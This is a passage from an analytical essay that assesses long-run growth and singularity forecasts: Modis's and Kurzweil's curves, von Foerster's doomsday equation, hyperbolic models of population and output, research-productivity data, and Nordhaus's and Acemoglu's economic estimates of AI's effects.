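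Modis had some warning from his own earlier work. In *The end of the internet rush*, Modis (2005) declared the boom over when 68 percent of Americans, 45 percent of Europeans and 8 percent of everyone else were online. By the 2012 chapter, his figure for everyone else had more than doubled, so he set a new ceiling.

The American forecast looked good for several years. According to the World Bank, internet use stayed between about 70 and 75 percent from 2010 to 2014, then rose to 90 percent by 2020. This is roughly the pattern Modis describes for successive S-curves, in which slow growth separates two rapid phases. He correctly expected a pause but mistook it for the ceiling. Fisher and Severini, who also discuss this forecast, note that an S-curve suits a percentage of the population better than world history, because a percentage has a natural maximum. The fitted ceiling was far too low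 even in this favourable case.

Modis's analysis of economic output was a better argument against Kurzweil's curve than for his own. Kurzweil drew a straight band through American output on a logarithmic scale, which implies a constant growth rate. Modis fitted an S-curve to the same series and got a total mismatch (chi-square) of 1,112, compared with 3,250 for the exponential. Both values are far larger than the number of data points, so unless he made the error bars too small, neither curve fits well. Growth did slow, however. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports that American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019.

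But Modis's curve had its midpoint in 2013, after which output should have risen by less each year. US output grew about 23 percent after inflation from 2002 to 2013 and about 31 percent from 2013 to 2024, according to the official national accounts. An S-curve growing at 2 percent a year at its midpoint would have risen by only about 22 percent over the second period. The recession of 2008 and 2009, which fell in the first period, probably made the curve seem to bend more than it did.

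Modis based his transistor forecast not on the data but on the expectation of Moore and others that only about three more doublings would occur, so he constrained the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s. Doubling every two years from 3,500 transistors in 1972 gives about 3.7 billion in 2012 and 117 billion in 2022. Three doublings after 2012 would have brought the count to about 29 billion. The record for 2022, which Thorstad cites, was 114 billion, almost exactly on the exponential. That processor, made by Apple, consists of two joined chips, but each chip alone has almost twice as many transistors as Modis's ceiling allows.

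Kurzweil deserves only part of the credit, because he too had expected Moore's law to end before 2020. Growth continued mostly because integrated circuits kept improving for longer than either man expected, which took steeply rising amounts of research. Manufacturers now stack some chips and layers of memory, but no new technology has replaced the integrated circuit, so Kurzweil's prediction that one would take over is still largely untested.

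Modis has also made successful predictions. Using data up to 1988, when some people feared for the survival of the species, he predicted that AIDS would level off at 2.3 percent of American deaths. The share leveled off there by about 1995, then declined as treatment improved. An epidemic meets the conditions he set out in 2007, since it multiplies and has a limited supply of what it needs. Even here the data were poor. When he updated the curve ten years later, official figures he had used had changed by as much as 80 percent.

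### Kurzweil's forecast of computing per dollar

In 2005 Kurzweil projected that $1,000 would buy about 10¹⁶ operations per second in 2023, which is also his estimate of the power of a human brain, and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s. His 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists the machines with the best price-performance from 1939 to 2023. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, the last machine listed, a Google chip for AI, falls short of the forecast by a factor of about 100.

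In January 2025 Nvidia launched its RTX 5090 graphics card at $1,999 and rated it at about 105 trillion standard 32-bit operations per second, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000. The company also advertises about 3,350 trillion operations per second at the much lower 4-bit precision that some AI programs can use, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per $1,000. Both figures are below the level forecast for 2023.

A factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings. If computing per dollar doubled every year, as Kurzweil said it did in 2001, it would reach the forecast level about seven years late, which is a small error for an 18-year forecast of something that grows so fast. The consequences for the 2040s are much larger, because getting from 10¹⁴ in 2023 to 10²⁶ in 2045 would take a doubling every six or seven months for 22 years. The essay's upper estimate for 2045 is 10¹⁹, a ten-millionth of the forecast. According to the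 essay, the 2024 book still relies on exponential growth in price-performance but no longer gives figures for future growth.

The shortfall counts against Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the growth rate keeps rising. It is much weaker evidence for Modis's view, since an exponential with a longer doubling time would also produce the shortfall.

Kurzweil's other forecasts have also tended to be too early. Volunteers from the online forum LessWrong checked 172 predictions he made in 1999 for 2009, and judged 42 percent true and 46 percent false. Of 105 predictions for 2019, they judged 24 percent true and 67 percent false. Many of the predictions that had failed in 2009 had come true by 2020.

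### Choosing a curve by habit

Modis and Kurzweil each erred in a consistent direction. Modis set his ceilings for the internet and transistors too low, as he had earlier for American Nobel laureates, where his ceiling was 18 percent short after ten years. Kurzweil's dates were too early. A forecaster who chose the curve afresh each time would presumably err in both directions.

Modis estimated that by 2007 he had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves, two or three a day for 22 years. He warned that fitting programs are biased towards low ceilings, and said he compensates by trying several fits and keeping the one with the highest ceiling. He also acknowledged that he had seen later data contradict excellent fits. Yet he regarded the S-curve as a natural law and blamed bad luck for the error in the Nobel forecast, which was within his expected margin.

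He wrote that a forecaster needs good reasons to use an S-curve, but he also accepted a good fit as a reason in itself, on the principle that whatever walks and quacks like a duck must be one. The early part of an S-curve and an exponential fit the data equally well, so Kurzweil could use the same principle to justify an exponential.

His treatment of Microsoft shows how much such forecasts depend on judgement. He fitted one S-curve to the company's quarterly revenue and another to its cumulative revenue, and got very different forecasts. He preferred the second, in which Microsoft was perhaps halfway through its growth and its revenue would soon fall unless the company changed so much that it became "a different species". Its revenue has since more than tripled after inflation. If the move into cloud computing counts as such a change, no result could have contradicted the forecast.

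A strong skeptic will conclude that neither man has an independent reason for his curve. Engineers look for a successor to the integrated circuit because they are under pressure to innovate, but that pressure doesn't guarantee that they will find one. Competition for a limited resource explains why growth must stop, but not where it will stop. Fisher and Severini make the related objection that an S-curve model of world history has to take as given the most important events, which are the ones it is supposed to explain.

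This is a good objection to forecasts for 2045 and beyond. It is less convincing for ten-year forecasts, since extending Moore's law from 2012 to 2022 would have been almost exactly right. But the same method would have failed for computing per dollar, and in 2012 nobody could have told from the fit alone which of the two trends would last.

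## Long-run series of population and output

Estimates of world population go back thousands of years and, like transistor counts, do not depend on anyone's choice of milestones. Yet a simple formula that fits many of these estimates well reaches infinity at a finite date, which was 13 November 2026 in the best-known version.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster, a cybernetics researcher at the University of Illinois, published this version in *Science* in November 1960 with Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. (The day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.) They began with a contrast between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth slows as they multiply and their numbers follow an S-curve. People can communicate and work together against nature, so von Foerster and his colleagues supposed that a larger human population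 would grow at a faster percentage rate:

dN/dt = a · N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, and a and k are constants. The solution is N = K / (T − t)^k, where K sets the scale and T is the date at which N becomes infinite. They fitted it to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that the growth is almost exactly hyperbolic. The typical error was about 7 percent, and the margin of error on the date was plus or minus 5.5 years.

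| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual compared with the equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 8% higher |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 12% higher |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 10% lower |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 | 71% lower |

The actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates, except the 2020 figure, which comes from Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*.

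For more than 30 years the equation's predictions of world population were too low. Umpleby titled a 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms reports in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994. The population fell behind the predictions around that time and never caught up.

Checking the growth rate would have revealed the problem much sooner. The equation implies growth of 0.99 / (2026.87 − t) a year, which is 1.5 percent in 1960, 3.7 percent in 2000 and 14 percent in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, fell below the equation's rate in the mid-1970s and was about 1 percent in 2020. The population stayed above the curve for almost two decades after the mid-1970s only because it had started above it. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Popular Science* that von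 Foerster's picture was right at exactly the moment it stopped being right, according to 24ur's *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*.

Growth slowed because people began having fewer children, first in rich countries and then almost everywhere. Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended this, calculating that stopping population growth would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). The population is still growing, partly because people live longer, and was about 8.3 billion on the predicted doomsday.

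TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, reads von Foerster's 1960 paper as arguing that some social, biological or ecological limit would keep the population within bounds. On that reading the forecast came true, although the 1960 paper did not specify which limit would apply or when.

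The historian Henry Adams had made a similar forecast half a century earlier. Fisher and Severini recount that he started from the doubling time of coal extraction, extended the acceleration to human thought, and in 1909 predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

### What a divergence shows

The number of people is always finite, so a formula that reaches infinity in 2026 must stop fitting before then. This gives only the latest possible date for the break. Population could start growing at a constant percentage rate, level off or decline. It could also follow the curve until just before that date and stop at an enormous value. A population that followed von Foerster's equation until a year before doomsday would have reached 179 billion.

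Two physicists have tried to say what comes after the break. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, uses

N(t) = C / √((T − t)² + τ²)

and Sergey Kapitsa, in 1996, used

N(t) = (C/τ) · arccot((T − t)/τ)

In both formulas, the population leaves the hyperbola roughly τ years before T. Long before T, both are nearly equal to C / (T − t), so data from the distant past cannot distinguish between them. But Yakovenko's curve peaks at C/τ in year T and then falls as fast as it rose, while Kapitsa's keeps rising towards a ceiling. With the same constants, that ceiling is π times as high as Yakovenko's peak.

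Yakovenko rejects Kapitsa's formula because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak in year T. He puts T at 2030, but the yearly increase had already begun to shrink by the early 2000s. He could make this argument only because the growth trend had already broken.

Yakovenko's own forecast also looks doubtful. He predicted that population would peak at 8.23 billion in 2030 and fall to 5.8 billion by 2062. It has already passed that maximum, and the United Nations does not expect a peak until the mid-2080s. Yakovenko allows that the decline may come a decade or two late. However, his curve is symmetric because of a mathematical technique that physicists use to remove infinities, and there is no demographic reason for population to fall as fast as it rose.

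Bellina and colleagues fitted a pure hyperbola to population data from 1000 to 2020, requiring it to match the actual population in 2020. The curve diverges in 2084, so extending the data by 62 years delayed doomsday by almost as long. Even this curve is too steep, implying growth of about 120 million people a year in the early 2020s, when the actual average was 75 million. That is an overestimate of 60 percent, though Bellina and colleagues regard the agreement as good.

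They also object that the model's population becomes infinite only if growth is continuous, and stays finite on every date if people are added once a year. This is correct but makes little practical difference. With their constants, the yearly version still reaches about half a trillion people in the late 2080s and then more than doubles every year.

Their more useful objection is that the model leaves out food shortages, limits on space and parents who want smaller families, so the date on which it diverges cannot show when any of these will start to matter. A divergence is therefore evidence of neither a coming slowdown nor a coming explosion.

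### Korotayev's refits of the milestones

The social scientist Andrey Korotayev found the same kind of curve in lists of milestones. In 2018 he took Modis's canonical milestones, which Kurzweil had also used, and a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions" that the physicist Alexander Panov had compiled independently from other sources. Like Modis, he divided 1 by the gap to the next event, and he treated the result as a rate y in milestones per year. He then looked for the date T that gave the best fit. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reports:

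Modis and Kurzweil: y = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Panov: y = 1.886 / (2027 − t)^1.01

A numerator of about 2 means that each milestone comes roughly halfway between the one before it and the singularity. Two thousand years before the singularity, milestones are about 1,000 years apart, and 200 years before it they are about 100 years apart.

The formulas account for 99.89 and 99.91 percent of the variation in the rate of milestones. Because that rate ranges from one milestone in several billion years to one every few decades, a fit of 99.9 percent on a logarithmic scale still allows a typical error of around 20 percent in each gap between milestones.

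Korotayev had doubted the lists himself, and complained about the choice and dating of many events. He began to take them seriously when two lists with no source in common gave nearly the same equation, with a date close to von Foerster's. But Modis and Panov both compiled their lists around the turn of the century, and if people remember recent events better, as Modis suspected, both lists could give an exponent near 1 and a date not far from then.

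In a later chapter, *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev concedes that biased perception can produce a hyperbolic series, but maintains that real acceleration is the main explanation. Population growth gives him some support, because it does not depend on which events people remember. He also cites Alexey Fomin's calculation that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 from one of Panov's revolutions to the next. If more people means more inventors, and inventions allow more people to live, the rate of milestones and the size of the population should rise together.

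Unlike Kurzweil, Korotayev does not expect technology to advance much faster around 2029. He reads the date as a sign of an inflection point, after which development slows for a long time. He bases this on population, which followed the same kind of curve towards nearly the same date but left the curve half a century early. He dates the turning point for both population and world output to 1973, and thinks the slowdown in milestones has also begun.

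This makes him a clearer example of a weak skeptic than Modis. He accepts the events, the single series and even the diverging formula, and disputes only what Kurzweil concludes from them. But the evidence for a slowdown comes from population and output since the 1970s, not from the formula. The Modis equation puts the first milestone after the Internet in about 2012, and Modis has since dated it to 2023. A gap of 28 years after the Internet milestone, instead of 17, fits a slowdown, but it is only one gap and depends on Modis's choice of date.

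The argument from population also assumes that only people invent things. If machines can do research, the number of researchers could keep rising after the human population has stopped growing.

### Snooks's alternative

In a 2020 chapter, Snooks accused singularity forecasters of unscientific historicism. He objected that they extend a pattern in past events without a tested theory of what causes it. Even a perfect fit to the data would not answer this objection, because it would not explain the cause.

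Snooks calls his alternative the dynamic-strategy theory. It holds that people try to survive and prosper through one of four strategies: larger families, conquest, commerce or new technology. A society grows while its main strategy works and stagnates when that strategy is exhausted, unless people find another. Ideas spread when a strategy creates a need for them, which Snooks (2005), in *Big History or Big Theory?*, calls "strategic demand". Unlike in Kurzweil's account, technology therefore does not drive itself. Snooks expects the next great change to be a "Solar Revolution", a shift to a new source of energy comparable to the Industrial Revolution.

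In 1996, before Kurzweil's book appeared, Snooks wrote that each major transformation in the history of life had taken only a third as long as the one before. *As Big as it Gets*, a review of one of his later books, calls this pattern the Snooks–Panov algorithm. If one transformation takes 300 years, the next three take about 100, 33 and 11 years, and all the transformations after the first take 150 years in total. The series therefore has an end date, as von Foerster's equation does, although Snooks never calculated one.

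Snooks can avoid the contradiction by saying that the pattern results from the strategies and will end when they change. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends entirely on his theory. "Strategic demand" is loose enough to explain almost any invention after the event, so it is hard to say what observation would count against it. Snooks explains better than Kurzweil why growth might stop, but his forecast is no more precise.

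### World output

A model that Michael Kremer published in 1993 explains both the hyperbola and why population stopped following it. In the model, each person has some chance of producing a useful idea, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population. Before the industrial age, better technology fed more people instead of making each person richer, so population rose in step with technology. Population therefore grows at a percentage rate proportional to its size, which is von Foerster's equation with an exponent of 1.

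In this feedback loop, more people produce more ideas, more ideas produce more output, and more output supports more people. The last step failed when richer families began to have fewer children. Output continued to grow, but the number of inventors no longer grew in proportion. *1960* (Alexander, 2019) describes this as the cancellation of the singularity and suggests that AI might restore the feedback by turning money into researchers.

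Before the break, output should have accelerated in much the same way as population. Bellina and colleagues assume that output K grows at a percentage rate proportional to population, and that population is proportional to the square root of output. This gives

dK/dt = c · K^(3/2)

where c is a constant, and the solution rises as 1 / (T − t)². They put T at 2048. The figure they give for world output in 2018 is nearly 30 times the usual estimates, however, which makes the date hard to trust. They also mention an older fit to output per person that diverged in 2005, and they regard its closeness to the financial crisis of 2008 as a coincidence.

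The most careful statistical treatment is David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. It uses estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. Roodman's model treats random shocks as part of history, so a good or bad century affects all later output, whereas earlier authors had fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as errors. The model therefore assigns probabilities to a range of possible futures. Roodman found that the percentage growth rate rises with output to the power of about 0.55, so a doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent. In the model's projections, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

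Without the shocks, a curve with this exponent that diverges in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 percent a year in 2019, roughly twice the actual rate. Roodman noted that growth had been slower in recent decades than his model predicted, and faster during the Industrial Revolution.

| Series | Fitted by | Date of divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Population to 1958 | Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | 2026 |
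| Population, hyperbolic from 1700 to 2000 | Yakovenko | 2030 |
| Population, 1000 to 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 |
| Modis's milestones | Korotayev | 2029 |
| Modis's milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2058 |
| Panov's milestones | Panov | 2004 |
| Panov's milestones | Korotayev | 2027 |
| Panov's milestones | Bellina and colleagues | 2016 |
| World output | Roodman | 2047 |

Different methods applied to Panov's list alone give three dates spanning 23 years. The agreement between Korotayev's dates and von Foerster's is therefore less striking than it looks, and no particular year in the table is reliable enough to plan around.

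Roodman took the divergence as a sign that the human economy is unstable over the long run and could either surge or collapse. He did not expect infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth can use up, some versions of the model ended in collapse. Long-run instability is the right conclusion to draw from a formula that diverges, and it is a much weaker claim than a forecast of a singularity in 2047.

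Tom Davidson used the same history in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He defined explosive growth as growth in world output of at least 30 percent a year, enough to double output in about two years and eight months. He put little weight on the exact dates extrapolated from the history, because he accepted that falling birth rates had broken the old feedback. He argued that AI systems able to replace human workers could restore it, because more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and so more output. Economic models in which machines can replace people in both production and research often give explosive growth, and Davidson put the chance of it this century at more than 10 percent.

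In this argument, the long-run series show only that growth has accelerated before and that the feedback can work. The forecast depends on whether AI can do researchers' work and whether something else, such as energy or the time experiments take, then becomes the bottleneck. Davidson uses the same evidence as transformationalists, but giving explosive growth more than a 10 percent chance does not by itself make someone even a weak transformationalist as Fisher and Severini define the term.

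### Garfinkel's doubts about the data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the early figures in these series count as data. There was no world census in 5000 BCE, so historians estimate early populations from scattered archaeological remains and assumptions about how many people the land could feed. Estimates of output rest largely on those population figures. A model fitted to such estimates may mostly reproduce the assumptions behind them.

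Population estimates are very uncertain even for fairly recent periods. Published estimates compiled by the US Census Bureau run from 170 to 400 million people for the year 1 and from about 250 to 345 million for the year 1000. Population may therefore have doubled over that millennium or shrunk by more than a third. Von Foerster's equation gives 95 million for the year 1, far below the lowest estimate, so its good fit over two millennia depended partly on which old estimates he used.

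Garfinkel considered another reading of the past, in which growth was roughly exponential for long periods and sped up in a few separate transitions, especially the adoption of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The growth rate would then depend on the kind of economy people had, rather than rising smoothly with the economy's size. A smooth hyperbola implies that acceleration is normal, whereas two or three transitions in 10,000 years are little help in predicting when the next one will come.

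Yakovenko unintentionally gives this reading some support. He finds that population grew exponentially until about 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster, and that its growth suddenly became four times as fast around 1700, which he attributes to fossil fuels. The hyperbola that points to 2030 fits only the three centuries after that. Garfinkel's objection also applies to his early figures, but the records since 1700 are much better and show the strongest acceleration.

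Garfinkel fits none of Fisher and Severini's four positions well. He disputes the data that weak skeptics accept, but he does not reject long-term forecasting or machine intelligence as strong skeptics do. He allows that AI could greatly speed up growth, but thinks the case for this must rest mainly on evidence about AI and the modern economy.

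## Research productivity and economic forecasts

Economists who study modern growth approach the dispute about curves by asking how existing ideas and research effort affect how fast people find new ideas. In their equation, the value of one exponent determines whether growth slows, stays steady or explodes. The data on this exponent come from the past century, so most of Garfinkel's doubts about ancient populations don't apply to them.

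### The idea-production equation

A common version, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones's work in the 1990s, is

dA/dt = δ · S · A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort (roughly the number of researchers), δ is a constant and φ is the feedback exponent, which measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Old ideas can help researchers, as the microscope helped biologists, and this raises φ. But researchers also use up the easy discoveries, which lowers φ and can make it negative. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ · S · A^(φ − 1).

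Suppose research effort stays constant, and technology starts at 1 and at first grows 2 percent a year.

| φ | Technology after 50 years | Growth rate after 50 years | Technology after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.3% | 4 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2% | 7.4 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 4% | Infinite |

With φ below 1, growth slows as technology improves. With φ equal to 1 it is exponential, and with φ above 1 it is hyperbolic.

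These cases resemble the stagnation, steady state and singularity that Fisher and Severini distinguish, though technology in the top row still quadruples in a century, which is more growth than "stagnation" suggests. More importantly, the match holds only if research effort is constant, and it has not been. If effort grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, the growth rate of technology settles at n / (1 − φ). With φ at 0.5 and 1 percent more researchers every year, that is 2 percent a year for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing.

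A world where each innovation makes the next one harder to find can therefore have steady exponential growth. Fisher and Severini mention that innovations in their stagnant world take more and more time and effort. But their model has no separate quantity for effort, so it can't represent a society that supplies more of it.

### Why chips kept improving while research productivity fell

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. To get that number, they divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that a pay rise would not count as more research. They applied the measure to the US economy since the 1930s, computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual companies.

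Transistor density on chips kept growing at about 35 percent a year, in line with Moore's law, but by 2014 sustaining that growth took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years.

For the US economy as a whole, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Most of the fall comes from the increase in effort, since growth slowed by a factor of less than two. To check whether productivity fell only because researchers are now spread over many more products, Bloom and colleagues also looked at single products such as chips and corn. They found much the same decline. The decline may be even steeper in drug development. Thorstad, who uses their chip result against the singularity hypothesis, also cites a fall from over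 40 approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

The growth rate of technology is research productivity multiplied by research effort. If productivity halves every 13 years while effort doubles, the growth rate stays the same and technology still grows exponentially.

Fisher and Severini overlook this when they write that research productivity is halving, "not doubling as would be expected by the transformationalists". If research productivity kept doubling, a constant number of researchers would produce faster and faster percentage growth, which requires φ above 1. Kurzweil's forecast for computing requires much less, because he expects spending on computers to rise exponentially too. Chips followed his exponential through the same four decades in which research productivity fell eighteenfold. Bloom and colleagues use Moore's law as an example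 of growth that continued because people kept putting more research into it, but Fisher and Severini say that the study highlights the end of Moore's law as a sign of a general slowdown.

The result is stronger evidence against Kurzweil's explanation of the curve than against the curve itself. In his simpler model, knowledge of computing grows in proportion to itself, with no separate role for researchers, which amounts to φ = 1. But if research effort grew by 6.7 percent a year and density by 35 percent, φ was about 0.8. With that exponent and research effort held at its 1971 level, density would have risen roughly a thousandfold by 2014, instead of the actual increase of about three-million-fold.

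This gives the weak skeptic a better argument than an S-curve fitted to transistor counts. The number of human researchers can't grow by 6.7 percent a year for long once the population has stopped growing and a large share of suitable people already do research. When research effort stops growing, percentage growth has to slow even if no physical limit is near, so a transformationalist needs a source of effort other than human researchers.

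### If AI supplies the research effort

AI could restore the feedback that falling birth rates broke in Kremer's account of population and output. Suppose better technology provides more AI researchers, so that S is proportional to A^κ. The exponent in the equation then becomes φ + κ, and growth is explosive if this sum is greater than 1.

Each doubling of chip density between 1971 and 2014 took about 14 percent more research than the one before. If each doubling allowed AI to supply over 14 percent more research, each would come sooner than the last. That threshold seems low, since twice the computing power could run about twice as many copies of an AI researcher.

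The bar is much higher for the whole economy. Productivity grew by somewhat under 2 percent a year while research productivity fell by about 5 percent a year, which puts φ at around −2. At that value, each doubling of technology takes about eight times as much research as the last. Even if AI took over all research, growth would probably slow if production still needed a fixed number of human workers, assuming capital earns its usual third or so of income.

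If machines could also do all the work in production, even φ = −2 would give explosive growth. Twice as many machines would make twice as much output, including twice as many new machines, so the economy would grow exponentially even without new ideas. Any improvement in technology would then raise the growth rate, and more and more machines would be doing research to find improvements. Davidson describes this condition as one in which labour, capital and technology can all accumulate, meaning that higher output increases the supply of each.

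Bloom and colleagues' figures measure how much harder ideas became to find, but whether AI will cause an explosion depends at least as much on how much of the research AI can do.

Bottlenecks are the main reason to expect that some work will remain. Fisher and Severini describe research by Acemoglu and two colleagues in which uneven innovation holds back growth because industries depend on one another's products. A car maker with excellent software still has to wait for better batteries. Chip research is similarly limited because engineers have to build and test their designs in factories that cost billions of dollars, and faster thinking does not speed up the factories. An AI system might find ways to do fewer tests, but nobody can estimate the size of that reduction from historical data.

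AI researchers seem to expect long delays between machines becoming able to do work and being used for it, though not with much confidence. Sarma and colleagues note that the surveyed researchers' median date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a set of tests for bottlenecks. The key quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one thing with another when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, people buy so much more of whatever gets cheaper that its share of total spending rises. If it is below 1, that share falls, and whatever has not become cheaper increasingly limits how fast the economy can grow.

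In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) applied this first to consumers. He looked at 89 categories of American consumption since 1929 and found that categories with rapidly falling prices tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percent a year. People spend less of their income on the things technology makes cheap and more on the rest, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease. Even if spending had shifted toward the categories with rapidly falling prices, there would have been no singularity, because growth would only have risen to the rate of the fastest-growing industry.

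Production is different because computers can help make more computers. In Nordhaus's simulation, the number of workers is constant, capital becomes 10 percent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 1.25. Growth doesn't change dramatically for decades, then becomes extremely rapid after about 70 years, although the rate of innovation stays constant. Wages also rise, by 200 percent a year in year 80, even though workers' share of income shrinks toward zero.

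He then listed what people should see in the data if the American economy were heading this way.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to place above or below it | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth speeds up | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
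| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It did, mainly because of software and other intellectual property | Positive |
| Productivity speeds up outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

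The last test addresses a complaint from Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers and software were much better than the statistics showed, other industries that bought them should show unexplained productivity growth.

Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests. In his simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year, his threshold for a singularity, when capital receives about 80 percent of income. At the recent pace, capital would reach that share around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant, and the share of computers alone had recently fallen.

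In the published version of the study, Nordhaus (2021) tentatively concludes that the singularity is not near and offers the tests as an early warning. His weak skepticism is more useful than Modis's because he accepts that a singularity is possible, gives a model in which it happens, and says what would change his mind. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* is less cautious and treats the failure of four of the six predictions as a failure of the model.

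There are two reasons to doubt that the warning would come early enough. Nordhaus extends the trends in a straight line, but a singularity is an acceleration, so on his own model his dates should be too late. The elasticity he estimates also reflects the machines people had before 2015, and he notes that it need not stay constant. His example is an airliner, where going from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. An economy could therefore look ordinary on his tests until machines replaced the last human in each process.

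A commenter on the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* sensibly accepted the test results as evidence against a singularity soon. They said that economic arguments alone would probably put the chance of one by 2100 below 50 percent, but they would still give it a meaningful chance of coming soon.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's estimate in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first released in 2024) does not include feedback. It relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the size of the saving multiplied by that part's share of output.

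Acemoglu took an existing estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of work in the US economy, measured by its value. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 percent of this within ten years, which gives 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with writers and customer-support workers suggested labour savings of about 27 percent. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the total saving is about 14 percent. Then

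0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over the whole decade. In a short version for Fortune (2024), he put this at about 0.06 percent a year. He considers 0.66 percent an upper limit, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Allowing for harder tasks lowers the figure to a little over half a percent. His estimate for total output is higher, at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because companies also invest more.

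The theorem can also produce higher forecasts. If AI affected half of all tasks and cut their costs by 30 percent, the formula would give a 15 percent gain over ten years, or about 1.4 percent a year. In 2024, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's framework with other readings of the evidence and got between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year. Their median of 0.68 is about ten times his estimate. The disagreement is mostly about how many tasks AI will take over and how much it will save. Acemoglu's 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, which may be a poor guide to language models.

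Other critics object to what Acemoglu leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that his own list of ways AI could raise productivity also includes improving tasks that machines already do and creating new tasks, and asks why his result is so far below other economists'. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objects that he excludes gains from better science because they may not arrive within ten years. If large gains came in years 10 to 15, Acemoglu's paper would be misleading even if all its numbers were right.

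The most important objection to using Acemoglu's estimate against a singularity is that he calculates a single improvement in A and leaves out any effect of AI on the rate at which people find new ideas. Fisher and Severini report that he is skeptical of any long-term forecast of AI's effect on research productivity. That may be a good reason not to put a number on the effect, but leaving it out of a forecast gives the same result as setting it to zero.

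Acemoglu has not changed his position. He told MIT that nobody yet knows where new tasks for people working with generative AI will come from, or which applications will change how people do things. In the Fortune article, he argued that AI could help doctors with diagnosis, but only if the models were much more reliable than those that write Shakespearean sonnets.

He also has a theoretical reason for expecting little from AI in difficult work. When developers lack good information about the desired outcome, he argues, they have to train AI on what people did in similar situations, and "learning from humans will not lead to better than human performance". For example, a hospital may have thousands of records of the treatments doctors chose without knowing which treatment would have been best for each patient.

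The argument is reasonable for such cases, but its conclusion is too broad. A system trained on many doctors' decisions could do better than most of those doctors, because their mistakes partly cancel out. In the customer-support study Acemoglu used, AI helped the least experienced workers most, apparently by passing on the habits of the best ones, which raises average performance without exceeding the best human. Where a computer can check the answer, as with programs and mathematical proofs, developers can reward AI for being right instead of for resembling people. AI has since gone beyond human results in mathematics.

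Fisher and Severini also warn of "model collapse", in which AI systems trained repeatedly on their own output get worse. In the experiments that showed this, generated text replaced much or all of the original human text. Later experiments that kept the human data and added generated data avoided the collapse, so it is a problem developers can manage, not a general limit.

### When the effects would become visible

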